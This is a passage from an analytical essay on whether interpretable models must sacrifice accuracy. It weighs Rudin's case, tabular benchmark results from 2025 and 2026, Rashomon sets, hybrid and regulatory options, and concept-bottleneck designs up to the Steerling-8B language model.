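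Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS made similar proportions of each kind of correct and incorrect prediction on the Broward County data. The list needs a defendant's age, sex and number of prior offences, while COMPAS needs more than 130 items. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and judges may not know this because they cannot see the model.

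This comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, because it shows that courts gained no accuracy by accepting secrecy. But it doesn't test well whether complex models predict better, since COMPAS may not be complex. Experts designed it by hand, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. Two other studies that Rudin cites are better evidence on complexity. They found standard and interpretable machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

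Rudin's last example is a competition that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.

These cases come from researchers promoting readable models, who may have chosen problems that suited such models. A fairer test would compare the methods on many datasets that neither side had picked.

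### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets it examined from earlier comparisons, discarding duplicates, artificial data, and tables made from images or text, among others. It then ran 16 methods, trying up to 200 random combinations of settings for most of them. One method was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the kind of GA2M that physicians edited for pneumonia and sepsis.

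They rank methods by *Elo rating*, a system from chess. If two methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that A does better than B on a dataset is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The rating of a default random forest is set at 1000. Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, so the researchers also calculate how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The table shows results after tuning each method's settings. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are popular programs for training boosted trees.

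| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM | 1450 | 9.0% |
| XGBoost | 1409 | 9.4% |
| EBM | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 882 | 31.4% |

By the formula, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 88%. Boosted trees are therefore usually more accurate, but people who want a readable model lose much more accuracy by choosing a linear model than by choosing an EBM.

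Since then, the best black boxes have become far more accurate than both. *Tabular foundation models* are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a set of labelled cases, such as past patients and whether they survived, the network can predict the outcomes of new cases without further training.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company report that introduces one such network, includes the TabArena rankings from the end of October 2026, with 99 entries on the same 51 datasets. The table below gives Elo ratings from those rankings. The three older methods are averages of several tuned versions, which makes them a little more accurate. The ratings can't be compared with those of 2025 because the set of competitors has changed.

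| Method | All datasets | Classification (38) | Regression (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained network | 1957 | 1929 | 2395 |
| LightGBM | 1411 | 1416 | 1515 |
| EBM | 1254 | 1302 | 1150 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1070 | 435 |

LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66% of classification datasets, where the model predicts a category such as whether a borrower will default, and on about 89% of regression datasets, where it predicts a quantity such as a price. The best pretrained network, Kumo-Tabular, should beat the EBM on about 98% of all the datasets and should beat LightGBM on about 96%.

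The average errors follow a similar pattern. The best entry's error was 20.6% lower than the EBM's, 17.1% lower than LightGBM's and only 4.4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. Replacing an EBM with boosted trees would therefore recover little of the lost accuracy, while replacing it with the best pretrained network would recover most of it. When Rudin wrote in 2018, the usual alternatives were boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. A readable model gives up more accuracy compared with the black boxes of 2026.

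### Where the simple model loses

Results differ widely between the 51 datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table gives Erickson and colleagues' 2025 results for tuned models. The first five rows show AUC, where higher is better, and the last three show the typical prediction error, where lower is better.

| Task | EBM | LightGBM | CatBoost | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.786 |
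| Default on credit cards | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.745 |
| Diabetes | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.834 | 0.831 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.816 |
| Satisfaction of airline passengers | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| Price of diamonds | 614 | 525 | 521 | 1143 |
| Structure of proteins | 4.23 | 3.38 | 3.40 | 5.19 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 4.75 |

The EBM matched boosted trees or came within 0.002 of them on the first four tasks. Even the early pretrained network TabPFNv2 scored only 0.801 on home-equity credit and 0.842 on diabetes.

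Despite its high score for airline passengers, the EBM ranks 14 in every 1,000 pairs of satisfied and dissatisfied passengers the wrong way round, compared with only 5 for boosted trees. For proteins its typical error is 25% larger than LightGBM's, and for aerofoil noise it is 47% larger than CatBoost's. These last two tasks probably involve several physical quantities acting together, and a model made of functions of one or two variables can't represent a combination of three or more.

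A developer can easily find out which kind of problem they have by training both kinds of model on the same data. If the scores are close, the readable model gives up little or no accuracy. If they are far apart, the cause may be a missing feature. For example, an EBM that receives only the width and length of a room needs a pair function to represent its area, but it needs only a curve if it also receives the area.

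The benchmark does not allow this kind of work. Erickson and colleagues say that they test the methods without designing new features, and that designing them could change the ranking. A comparison on fixed data cannot test Rudin's claim about successive rounds of work, so the results do not contradict it.

The benchmark also uses only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate. The test cases then contain the same misleading patterns as the training cases, such as the one for asthma, and a model that uses them scores higher. Some of the advantage of black boxes could come from patterns that an expert would want to remove, but the scores don't show how much.

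BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes tasks in which models must predict later periods or unfamiliar groups. The results Cheng and colleagues reproduce from it include linear models but no EBM. On its classification tasks, LightGBM should beat the linear model on about 75% of datasets, compared with 88% in TabArena. This might mean simple models lose less when conditions change, but the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

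### Why an accurate simple model often exists

On some problems, very different methods reach almost the same accuracy. Rudin explains this with the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the error, $f^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. If the best error is 20% and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of up to 21%. Rudin argues that limited data are usually not enough to single out one model, so the set is often large. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read.

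Noise in the outcomes makes this more likely. Suppose a complex model would be wrong about 4% of patients if the outcome depended only on their condition, and a simple model would be wrong about 10%. Now suppose that luck reverses the outcome for a share $\rho$ of patients, whatever their condition. A model with an error of $e$ before the reversals is now wrong in two situations: when it was right and luck reversed the outcome, and when it was wrong and luck did not. Its new error is

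$$(1-\rho)\,e+\rho\,(1-e)=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,e$$

If luck reverses 30% of outcomes, the complex model's error rises to 31.6% and the simple model's to 34%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.4, so with a margin of 3 points the simple model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

The complex model may also lose its remaining advantage, because it can more easily fit reversals that will not happen again and needs more data to avoid doing so. A gap of 2.4 points is also hard to measure. With 1,000 test patients, chance alone typically shifts either model's error rate by about 1.5 points.

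This fits the pattern in the benchmark. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness or losing a job, that no model can predict from the application. Chance affects measurements of aerofoil noise much less, so a model that captures more of the physics gets the full benefit in accuracy. The relationship between features and outcome may also be simpler in lending, so chance may not be the only reason for the pattern.

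Rudin offers the argument as a reason to expect simple models, not as a proof. A large Rashomon set could consist entirely of complicated models that differ only in small details. Even if it contains a simple model, finding it can be difficult, because searching for the best short rule list or scoring system is computationally hard. A developer who stops searching too early may wrongly conclude that a readable model has to be less accurate.

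A readable model therefore takes extra effort to build. One of Rudin's collaborators, a physician, spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand, adding and removing features and rounding the weights. Programs can now do this, but someone who understands the subject still has to decide what counts as readable. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

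### Correcting a fault by choosing another model

If the Rashomon set contains many models of about equal accuracy, a developer can also look for one without the fault instead of editing the faulty model.

Suppose a hospital's best GAM has an AUC of 0.857 but includes a term that lowers the risk score of patients with asthma. The developer retrains the model so that asthma cannot lower the score. If the new AUC is 0.855 and the hospital accepts a loss of up to 0.005, the new model is an acceptable replacement.

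As with any retraining, the asthma effect can move into related features. A developer should therefore look for a model without the fault in asthma, wheezing or inhaler prescriptions. Such a model is harder to find and may be less accurate.

Some faults may be impossible to avoid this way. If a false pattern is strong in the data, every model without it will be noticeably less accurate on those data, so the Rashomon set will contain no corrected model. Hsiao and colleagues' edits to the earthquake model, for example, reduced its accuracy by far more than any reasonable margin would allow. The developer then has to decide whether to trust the data or the expert, as with any other edit.

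People can also use this freedom to hide a fault. Chang and colleagues' GAMs for the COMPAS data were about equally accurate but gave race very different effects, so a company could publish the one in which race hardly seems to matter. An auditor should therefore ask what other models the company trained and compare the predictions for each racial group.

### Sending the difficult cases to a black box

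A *hybrid model* uses a readable model for some cases and a black box for the rest. For instance, a bank could use a short rule list for applicants it can classify confidently and a neural network for the others.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The rule list is as accurate as the network for 800 of them, and each model would be wrong about 40 of these. The other 200 are borderline cases, of whom the network would misjudge 60 and the rule list 80. The bank can then choose between three systems:

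| System | Mistakes | Applicants with a readable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Network for everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Rule list for 800, network for 200 | 100 | 800 |
| Rule list for everyone | 120 | 1,000 |

The hybrid gives 80% of applicants a readable decision with no loss of accuracy, so it is clearly better than using the network for everyone. But the other 200 applicants receive 60 of the 100 wrong decisions. They have the most reason to challenge a decision, and they are the only ones who can't check how the bank reached it.

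Using the rule list for everyone would give these 200 people readable decisions but misjudge 20 more of them than the network would. Some might prefer the more accurate decision, while others might prefer one they can check, especially if they can have a mistake corrected. If people could correct half of the rule list's 80 mistakes by pointing to a wrong entry or an inappropriate rule, only 40 would remain, fewer than the network's 60. So a model's accuracy alone is not enough to decide which system treats these applicants better.

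The borderline group may also differ from the rest of the population. Recent immigrants and young people often have short credit histories, so a rule list would probably send a larger share of them to the network. A bank that reports only that 80% of its decisions are readable could conceal a much lower figure for these groups.

Repairs are limited in the same way, because an editor can correct the readable part directly, but any patient or applicant whose case goes to the black box is still exposed to its faults. An override rule can protect them, but only from faults that the model's owner already knows about.

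### Who can choose

Only people who can train a model, or persuade someone else to, can choose freely between the two approaches. A hospital with its own patient records can train an EBM and a black box on the same data and compare them. Since it controls the training, it has little reason to start with a black box and a post hoc explanation. It can use the black box to find out what accuracy is possible, a use Rudin also accepts, and then decide whether the difference in accuracy justifies giving up a readable model.

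An organisation that buys a model has fewer options. If it has past cases with known outcomes, it can train a readable model and compare the two without seeing inside the product. The comparison of the three-rule list with COMPAS used public records from Florida and did not require the company's formula. A buyer can also ask for a readable model before signing a contract, when it has the most influence over the seller.

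Without such records, the organisation can still run the model on altered inputs, use post hoc explanations to look for suspicious behaviour, and override the output where it finds a fault. These methods are weaker than reading and editing a model, but the alternative may be to use the model unchecked. A defendant or loan applicant usually can't run the model, and depends on what the court or bank chooses to disclose.

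Lack of skill can also limit the choice. Rudin says that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models, and that universities teach deep learning much more often. Free programs for training EBMs have made additive models easier to build since she wrote, but finding false patterns in these models still takes someone who knows the subject.

### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

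Companies that sell models have a reason not to offer readable ones. They can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but hardly anyone would pay for each use of three rules that fit on a card. The people who suffer from a wrong prediction are usually not the company's customers. Rudin sees policy as the only way to overcome this obstacle.

She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Regulators could treat selling such a black box as a form of false advertising. Governments or charities could pay developers a lump sum for a model and release it to the public, so that developers would still have a reason to build one. She notes that the European Union's data protection law requires at most an explanation, and does not make clear whether the explanation must be accurate.

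The proposal leaves open what "the same level of performance" means. On credit-card default, the EBM's AUC was 0.783 and LightGBM's was 0.785. If a difference of 0.002 is enough to permit the black box, sellers will nearly always be able to find such a difference, and the pretrained networks of 2026 will make this easier. A workable rule would need a margin based on how much harm a mistake could do. It would also need suitable test data, because on biased records an uncorrected black box could appear more accurate than a readable model that doctors had repaired.

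A regulator would also have to decide which models count as interpretable. Rudin thinks the definition must vary by field, but a company could use this flexibility to pass off a model with thousands of terms as readable. Someone also has to search for an interpretable model that is equally accurate. If the seller has to show that none exists, trying a few models won't prove it, and the seller has an incentive to try them badly. Comparing a carefully tuned neural network with a decision-tree program from 1984 would make almost any black box look necessary.

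Rudin admits that the rule would not solve every problem and that, if governments applied it too broadly, companies might stop working on models that benefit society. She therefore also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators would not have to define equal performance, since buyers and courts could judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies using the black box. The rule would also force companies to try a readable model at least once. To keep them from doing so carelessly, a regulator could require them to let independent researchers train competing models on the same data, with privacy protections where the records are sensitive.

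## Does the trade-off hold for image and language models?

Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate mainly concerns tables of meaningful features. In a photograph, each feature is only the brightness or colour of one pixel. A GAM could learn a curve for the pixel in row 40, column 212, but reading it would be uninformative, because that pixel may be part of a bird's wing in one photograph and part of the sky in the next. Single words are easier to interpret than single pixels, but "bank" means something different beside "river" than beside "loan", and a model that only adds up a separate contribution from each word cannot represent that difference.

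Developers who want a readable image or language model therefore usually let an ordinary network turn pixels or words into *concepts* that people have named, and make only the later steps readable.

### Predicting concepts first

Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model* in 2020. It computes its output in two stages:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

For a knee X-ray $x$, the first stage $\phi$ is a neural network that gives each concept in $c$ a value, for example from 0 ("no bone spurs") to 1 ("bone spurs"). The second stage $\psi$, often a weighted sum, computes the arthritis severity $y$ from these values alone.

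The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the final answer. If the two stages train together, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(\phi_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

The first part penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concepts. If $\lambda$ is zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle units have no particular meaning.

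The bottleneck lets a person correct the model while using it. Suppose the second stage computes severity as 0.4 + 1.5 × bone spurs + 1.0 × joint narrowing. For one patient the network gives bone spurs a value of 0.2 and joint narrowing 0.6, so the severity is 1.3. A radiologist who can see an obvious spur changes the 0.2 to 1, and the severity rises to 2.5. Koh and colleagues tried the design on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks and improved when they replaced the model's mistaken concept values with correct ones.

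Such a correction helps one patient, and the network may miss the same kind of spur in the next. An editor can also change the weight that the second stage gives to bone spurs, which affects every patient, just as changing a weight in logistic regression does. Neither change alters the first stage. If the network recognises bone spurs partly by a hospital tag in the corner of the image, the concept values will look sensible and the readable part of the model will not show the tag.

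Madsen and colleagues raise the same objection to another design, in which a network answers a question by assembling a small program such as "find, filter, take the largest number". Anyone can read the program, but each step is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept's value can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose a model has to tell American goldfinches from yellow warblers, and its only concept is "yellow breast". The correct value is 1 for both species, so the second stage can't use it to tell them apart. But if the stages train together, the first can learn to output 0.75 for goldfinches and 0.95 for warblers, and the second can learn to call anything above 0.85 a warbler. Both values round to 1, so the concept seems accurate, and the model also identifies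 the species correctly.

A birdwatcher looking at a goldfinch sees that the model has scored "yellow breast" at 0.75 and changes the score to 1, because the breast is plainly yellow. The model's answer then changes from goldfinch to warbler. The correction was accurate, but it made the prediction worse because it erased information about the species that was encoded in the exact score.

Koh and colleagues could prevent this by training the second stage on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use small differences between 0.75 and 0.95. Corrections are then safe, but the model cannot distinguish the two birds until someone adds a concept that differs between them, such as bill shape.

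Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, derive this limit from a general rule of information theory:

$$I(Y;C)\le I(Y;Z)$$

Here $I(Y;Z)$ is the amount of information about the answer $Y$ in the network's representation of the input, $Z$, and $I(Y;C)$ is the amount in the concepts $C$. Because the network computes the concepts from $Z$, they can never contain more information about $Y$ than $Z$ does. If they contain less, even the best second stage will lose accuracy. A developer can lengthen the list of concepts or add a *residual*, an extra channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out. The residual can restore the accuracy, but people cannot read it.

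### Converting a trained network

Labelling thousands of images with concepts is expensive, and many organisations already have a trained network. A *post hoc concept bottleneck*, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues described in 2023, adapts such a network. The developer finds a direction in the network's activations for each concept, for instance by comparing images with and without snow. A new final stage predicts the label from a weighted sum of the image's positions along these directions.

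This makes some repairs much simpler than in ordinary networks. If the weighted sum uses snow as evidence for wolves, the developer can set that weight to zero without retraining, and snow no longer counts in the sum for any photograph. The repair may be incomplete if the developer has added a residual to recover accuracy. The residual still receives the full activations, so it may still use snow in ways the weighted sum missed. The directions may also be imprecise, like the necktie direction that overlapped with beards.

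Some developers avoid labelling altogether by asking a pretrained model that handles both images and text whether each concept is present. Barbiero and colleagues tested three such models on a simple concept, redness, using increasingly red copies of one image of a handwritten digit. The models often ranked the copies wrongly and disagreed with each other in most cases. When the researchers swapped the left and right images in a pair, two of the models sometimes changed their answer about which was redder.

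The researchers then took the worst of the three and ignored its verbal answers. They made a set of example images ordered by redness, matched each test image to the example with the most similar activations, and ranked the test images accordingly. The ranking was perfect, so the activations contained the right information and the error arose when the model turned it into an answer. Redness is an unusually convenient concept, though, because a program can generate examples in exactly the right order, whereas a doctor would have to put examples of bone spurs in order.

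### A language model with a concept layer

The largest test of this approach so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. The company's business is models of this kind, and it offers Steerling-8B through its own product, so most of the evidence about the model comes from the people selling it.

Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B instead fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens. It learns to do this during training by restoring tokens that have been hidden.

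To create the concepts, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million passages, then merged the tags into 33,732 named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". They then trained a smaller network to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

The concept layer sits at the very end of the network. An ordinary language model computes an internal state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, and multiplies it by a list of weights $W_y$ to get the score of each possible next token $y$. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Steerling-8B first splits the state into three parts:

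$$h=\sum_i k_i K_i+\sum_j u_j U_j+\varepsilon$$

Each named concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$, and $k_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The directions $U_j$ belong to another 101,196 concepts that nobody named in advance and that the network learned for itself. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the scores depend linearly on $h$, they split in the same way:

$$\text{score}_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

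Suppose the named concepts add 3 to the score of the token "surgery", the unnamed ones add 4 and the residual subtracts 1. The score is then 6, and a user can break the 3 down into, say, 2.5 from "hospital care" and 0.5 from "medical training". After its final rounds of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for any one token.

The researchers call a model *inherently interpretable* with respect to a particular kind of explanation if it meets five conditions:

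- *Nativeness*: the quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts how much the output will change when someone changes one of these quantities, to within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: the training has prepared the model for such changes.
- *Interpretation*: the names people see describe the quantities accurately.
- *Coverage*: the named or listed quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

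Validity addresses a weakness of methods like LIME and SHAP. When these methods remove a word from a text, they may give the network an input unlike anything in its training data, and its output may then be a poor guide to the word's normal role. Steerling-8B was trained throughout on text with hidden tokens, so hiding one produces the kind of input it was trained on.

The definition is useful because someone can check each condition separately, but it is a much weaker standard than being able to read the model. The researchers acknowledge that it guarantees only specified kinds of explanation and does not make the whole network understandable. The concept layer contains about 4% of the parameters. A user can see that "hospital care" raised the score of "surgery", but the 32 layers that classified the passage as being about hospital care are as opaque as in any other language model.

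### What the exact split leaves open

The split is exact because the residual is defined as the state minus the other two parts, so the three parts would add up to $h$ even if every concept direction were random. To make the model use the concepts, the researchers added training penalties for wrong concept labels, for a large residual, and for overlap between named and unnamed concepts. They also randomly dropped parts of the residual during training so that the model would rely on it less.

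Coverage is the concepts' share of the total size of the three contributions, ignoring their signs. In the "surgery" example this is (3 + 4)/(3 + 4 + 1), or 87.5%. The average for Steerling-8B was 87.6%, so about 12% of the score by this measure passes through the residual. The 87.6% includes the unnamed concepts, so the share from named concepts is lower, but the measure does not separate the two.

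The residual also matters more than one may expect from the 12% figure. When the researchers trained a smaller model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, its predictions were clearly worse from the start. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text from four options, it scored about 31%, against 36% with the residual. Guessing scores 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers kept the residual for this reason.

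The names can also introduce errors. To check them, the researchers showed people lists of words typical of passages with a given concept label. People rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. But in an earlier round, people recognised a concept in the list in only 55% of their responses. This study tested only the labels on the training text. To check the directions in the finished model, the researchers asked another language model to rate how well the tokens that each direction promotes fit its name. The average rating was 3.77, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do.

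*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that leakage is a danger here too. A direction named "sports" might also carry information about gender. Removing "sports" would still change the scores by exactly the stated amount, but a reader would be wrong about what had been removed. To limit this, the researchers often gave the last step the true concept labels instead of the model's own values. In the smaller test models, stopping this practice early on reduced the match between names and tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6 but did not change how well the models predicted text, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

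### What the concept layer costs

The main claim in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is that readability costs a small, fixed amount and not a growing penalty as models get larger. To test it, the researchers trained models of many sizes with and without the concept layer. They did this both for the usual left-to-right design and for the fill-in-the-blanks design. For each family they fitted the best prediction error $L$ that a given amount of computation $C$ could achieve:

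$$L = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means the error falls faster. Adding the concept layer changed $\alpha$ from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the others.

These results show no sign of a growing penalty, but the penalty is not fixed either, because a fixed difference in the exponent produces a changing difference in the error. With a thousand times more computation, the concept model's error relative to the plain left-to-right model's would fall by about 7%, and the concept model would eventually become better. The researchers do not believe this would happen. They suggest that the concept layer, which makes up as much as 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, overloads those models and makes the curve look steeper than it is. If so, the experiment is too small to measure the long-run penalty.

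The controlled comparison also covers a narrower range of computation than the "three orders of magnitude" the researchers mention. The plain models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the concept models between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. The range is three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no matching plain model. Its error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted by their best fit to the smaller models.

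The researchers had no twin of Steerling-8B, so they compared it with other companies' open models of similar size. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests before the models were trained to follow instructions, and on six tests, some of them different, afterwards.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
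| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The researchers describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of its peers, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That fits the first column, where it scores 11% below the peers' average of 57.8. In the second column it scores 26% below their average of 45.4, and in both columns it scores far below the three strongest models.

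The concept layer is probably not responsible for all of this. Steerling-8B had less computation than its peers, and its developers made mistakes unrelated to concepts. They included little mathematics and code in the training data, and they hid too many tokens late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge. A second, shorter round of training fixed part of the damage and raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 17 points. So the comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can match ordinary open models from a few years earlier, but not how much better the same model would have been without the layer.

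### Steering by concept

Guide Labs presents the concepts as a way to control the model as well as to explain it. The researchers add a concept's direction to the model's internal state to make it write about that concept. They tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept was present and one for how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

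| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the second round of training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after it | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the second round, steering did not activate about a third of the concepts, however strongly the researchers applied it. The model's training had not included steering, so they added a short phase to train it to respond. Steering then improved, but the combined score was still no better than the earlier model's score when the prompt simply described the concept.

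The exact split also does not let anyone predict what steering will do, because the researchers add the direction at many layers, and later layers transform it in ways that nobody can read. Editing the concept layer directly would change the scores predictably if the residual stayed fixed, but recalculating the residual after the edit would cancel the change exactly.

Even a predictable edit can have unwanted effects. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "academic and commercial publishing", words about publishing became less likely, as intended. But unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because they happened to point the opposite way. To prevent this, the researchers lower the scores of words that the concept promotes and leave all the others alone:

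$$\text{score}_v \;\rightarrow\; \text{score}_v - s\cdot\max(0,\,a_v)$$

Here $a_v$ is how much the concept promotes word $v$, and $s$ is the strength of the edit. An editor who deletes a curve from a GAM can see from the curve whose scores will go up. The same information exists for a concept edit, but it is spread over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

These experiments measure whether the model writes about a topic on demand, which is easier than repairing a fault. A closer test of repair would be like the one in which people removed signs of gender from a classifier of professors and nurses.

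### A test by other researchers

Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling-8B from outside Guide Labs, but not fully independently, since Guide Labs thanks Barbiero for comments on its paper. They measured how small changes to the input move the model's final internal state, and how much of that movement the named concepts can account for. A score of 0 means the concepts account for all of the movement, and 1 means they account for none. With the 500 or so most active concepts, about 1.5% of the named ones, the score fell below 0.1. When they applied a similar test to the step-by-step reasoning that another language model, Qwen2.5, wrote out with its answers, the score was above 0.8.

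The result suggests that the concepts are much more closely connected to Steerling-8B's predictions than written reasoning is to Qwen2.5's. It is weaker evidence that the concepts' names are meaningful. The model computes every concept value from the same internal state, and enough different readings of a state will account for everything in it, whatever their names. The figure of 500 would be more informative alongside the result for 500 arbitrary readings.

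Barbiero and colleagues also point out that five hundred concepts are too many for a person to check for each token. When they switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, the model's predictions got worse.

### Keeping the readable part separate

Barbiero and colleagues' main aim is a general theory of how to design readable models. They start from three requirements: the model and its user must mean the same thing by each concept, the output must depend only on the concepts, and the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. The second requirement rules out a residual, which language models seem to need, so they propose a way of adding one without spoiling the readable part:

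$$f(z)=F(c(z))+r(z)$$

$F$ is the readable model and $r$ is the residual. If the two train together, the residual may learn the task first and leave little for $F$ to learn. Barbiero and colleagues therefore train $F$ as if the residual did not exist, and train $r$ only to correct $F$'s errors. Switching off $r$ later leaves exactly the model that training $F$ alone would have produced. They also train the full model to respond to a change in a concept as $F$ would.

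They compared this design with three others and an ordinary language model, all small, on a collection of simple children's stories with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured the loss in performance by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A pure concept bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model, probably because topics and styles help little with choosing between "a" and "the". The three designs with residuals, including theirs, came within what the researchers call a small factor of the ordinary model, and theirs came closest.

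They write in their abstract that such models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. Their measurements do not support claims this strong. Even the best readable design had a higher perplexity than the ordinary model. With the residual switched off, it did about as badly as the pure bottleneck, so its improvement over the bottleneck came from the residual, which nobody can read.

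The separation makes control more reliable. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect on the next token that it had in the pure bottleneck. Barbiero and colleagues' design doubled that effect, and switching the residual on or off did not change it. A small copy of Steerling's design had the weakest average effect, but it was the best at suppressing a group of concepts, reducing the probability of the associated words almost to zero. The researchers changed concepts in that model by a different method, adding directions to early layers, so both results may be due as much to the method as to the design.

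### Networks with few connections

Another way to make a network readable is to simplify its connections and work out afterwards what its units mean. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained *transformers*, the usual kind of network for language models, with most of their weights forced to zero. Each unit then receives input from only a few others, so a person can trace the few units that produce a simple behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right quotation mark. This makes part of the network's computation readable, which Steerling's concept layer is not designed to do.

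In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made predictions substantially worse. Larger networks improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barbiero and colleagues add that limiting the number of connections restricts how a network computes but not what its parts mean, so someone still has to work out what each unit represents and may get it wrong.

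A small experiment on attention illustrates how a restricted model can perform almost as well as an ordinary one because the restriction is weak. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, trained a 124-million-parameter model to direct its attention within groups of related words. The best version's perplexity was only 4% above the ordinary model's, but its attention followed the groups only slightly more, scoring 0.19 against 0.12. The strictest version scored 0.51, and its perplexity was 22% higher.

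### The distance to the strongest models

All of these models are small by current standards. Steerling-8B is by far the largest, and Meta used about 500 times as much computation to train the largest, 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 2024. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than that version. Nobody has shown that a concept layer works at such a scale, or that it would explain the abilities people most want to understand, such as planning a long task or finding a proof.

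Guide Labs expects the layer to make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model of that size, an estimate that assumes the list of concepts stays the same. A list of topics and styles may be enough to explain why a model used the word "surgery", but explaining a plan or a proof would probably take many more concepts, including other kinds. The company hopes to reach millions of concepts, and someone would have to check that they are named correctly.
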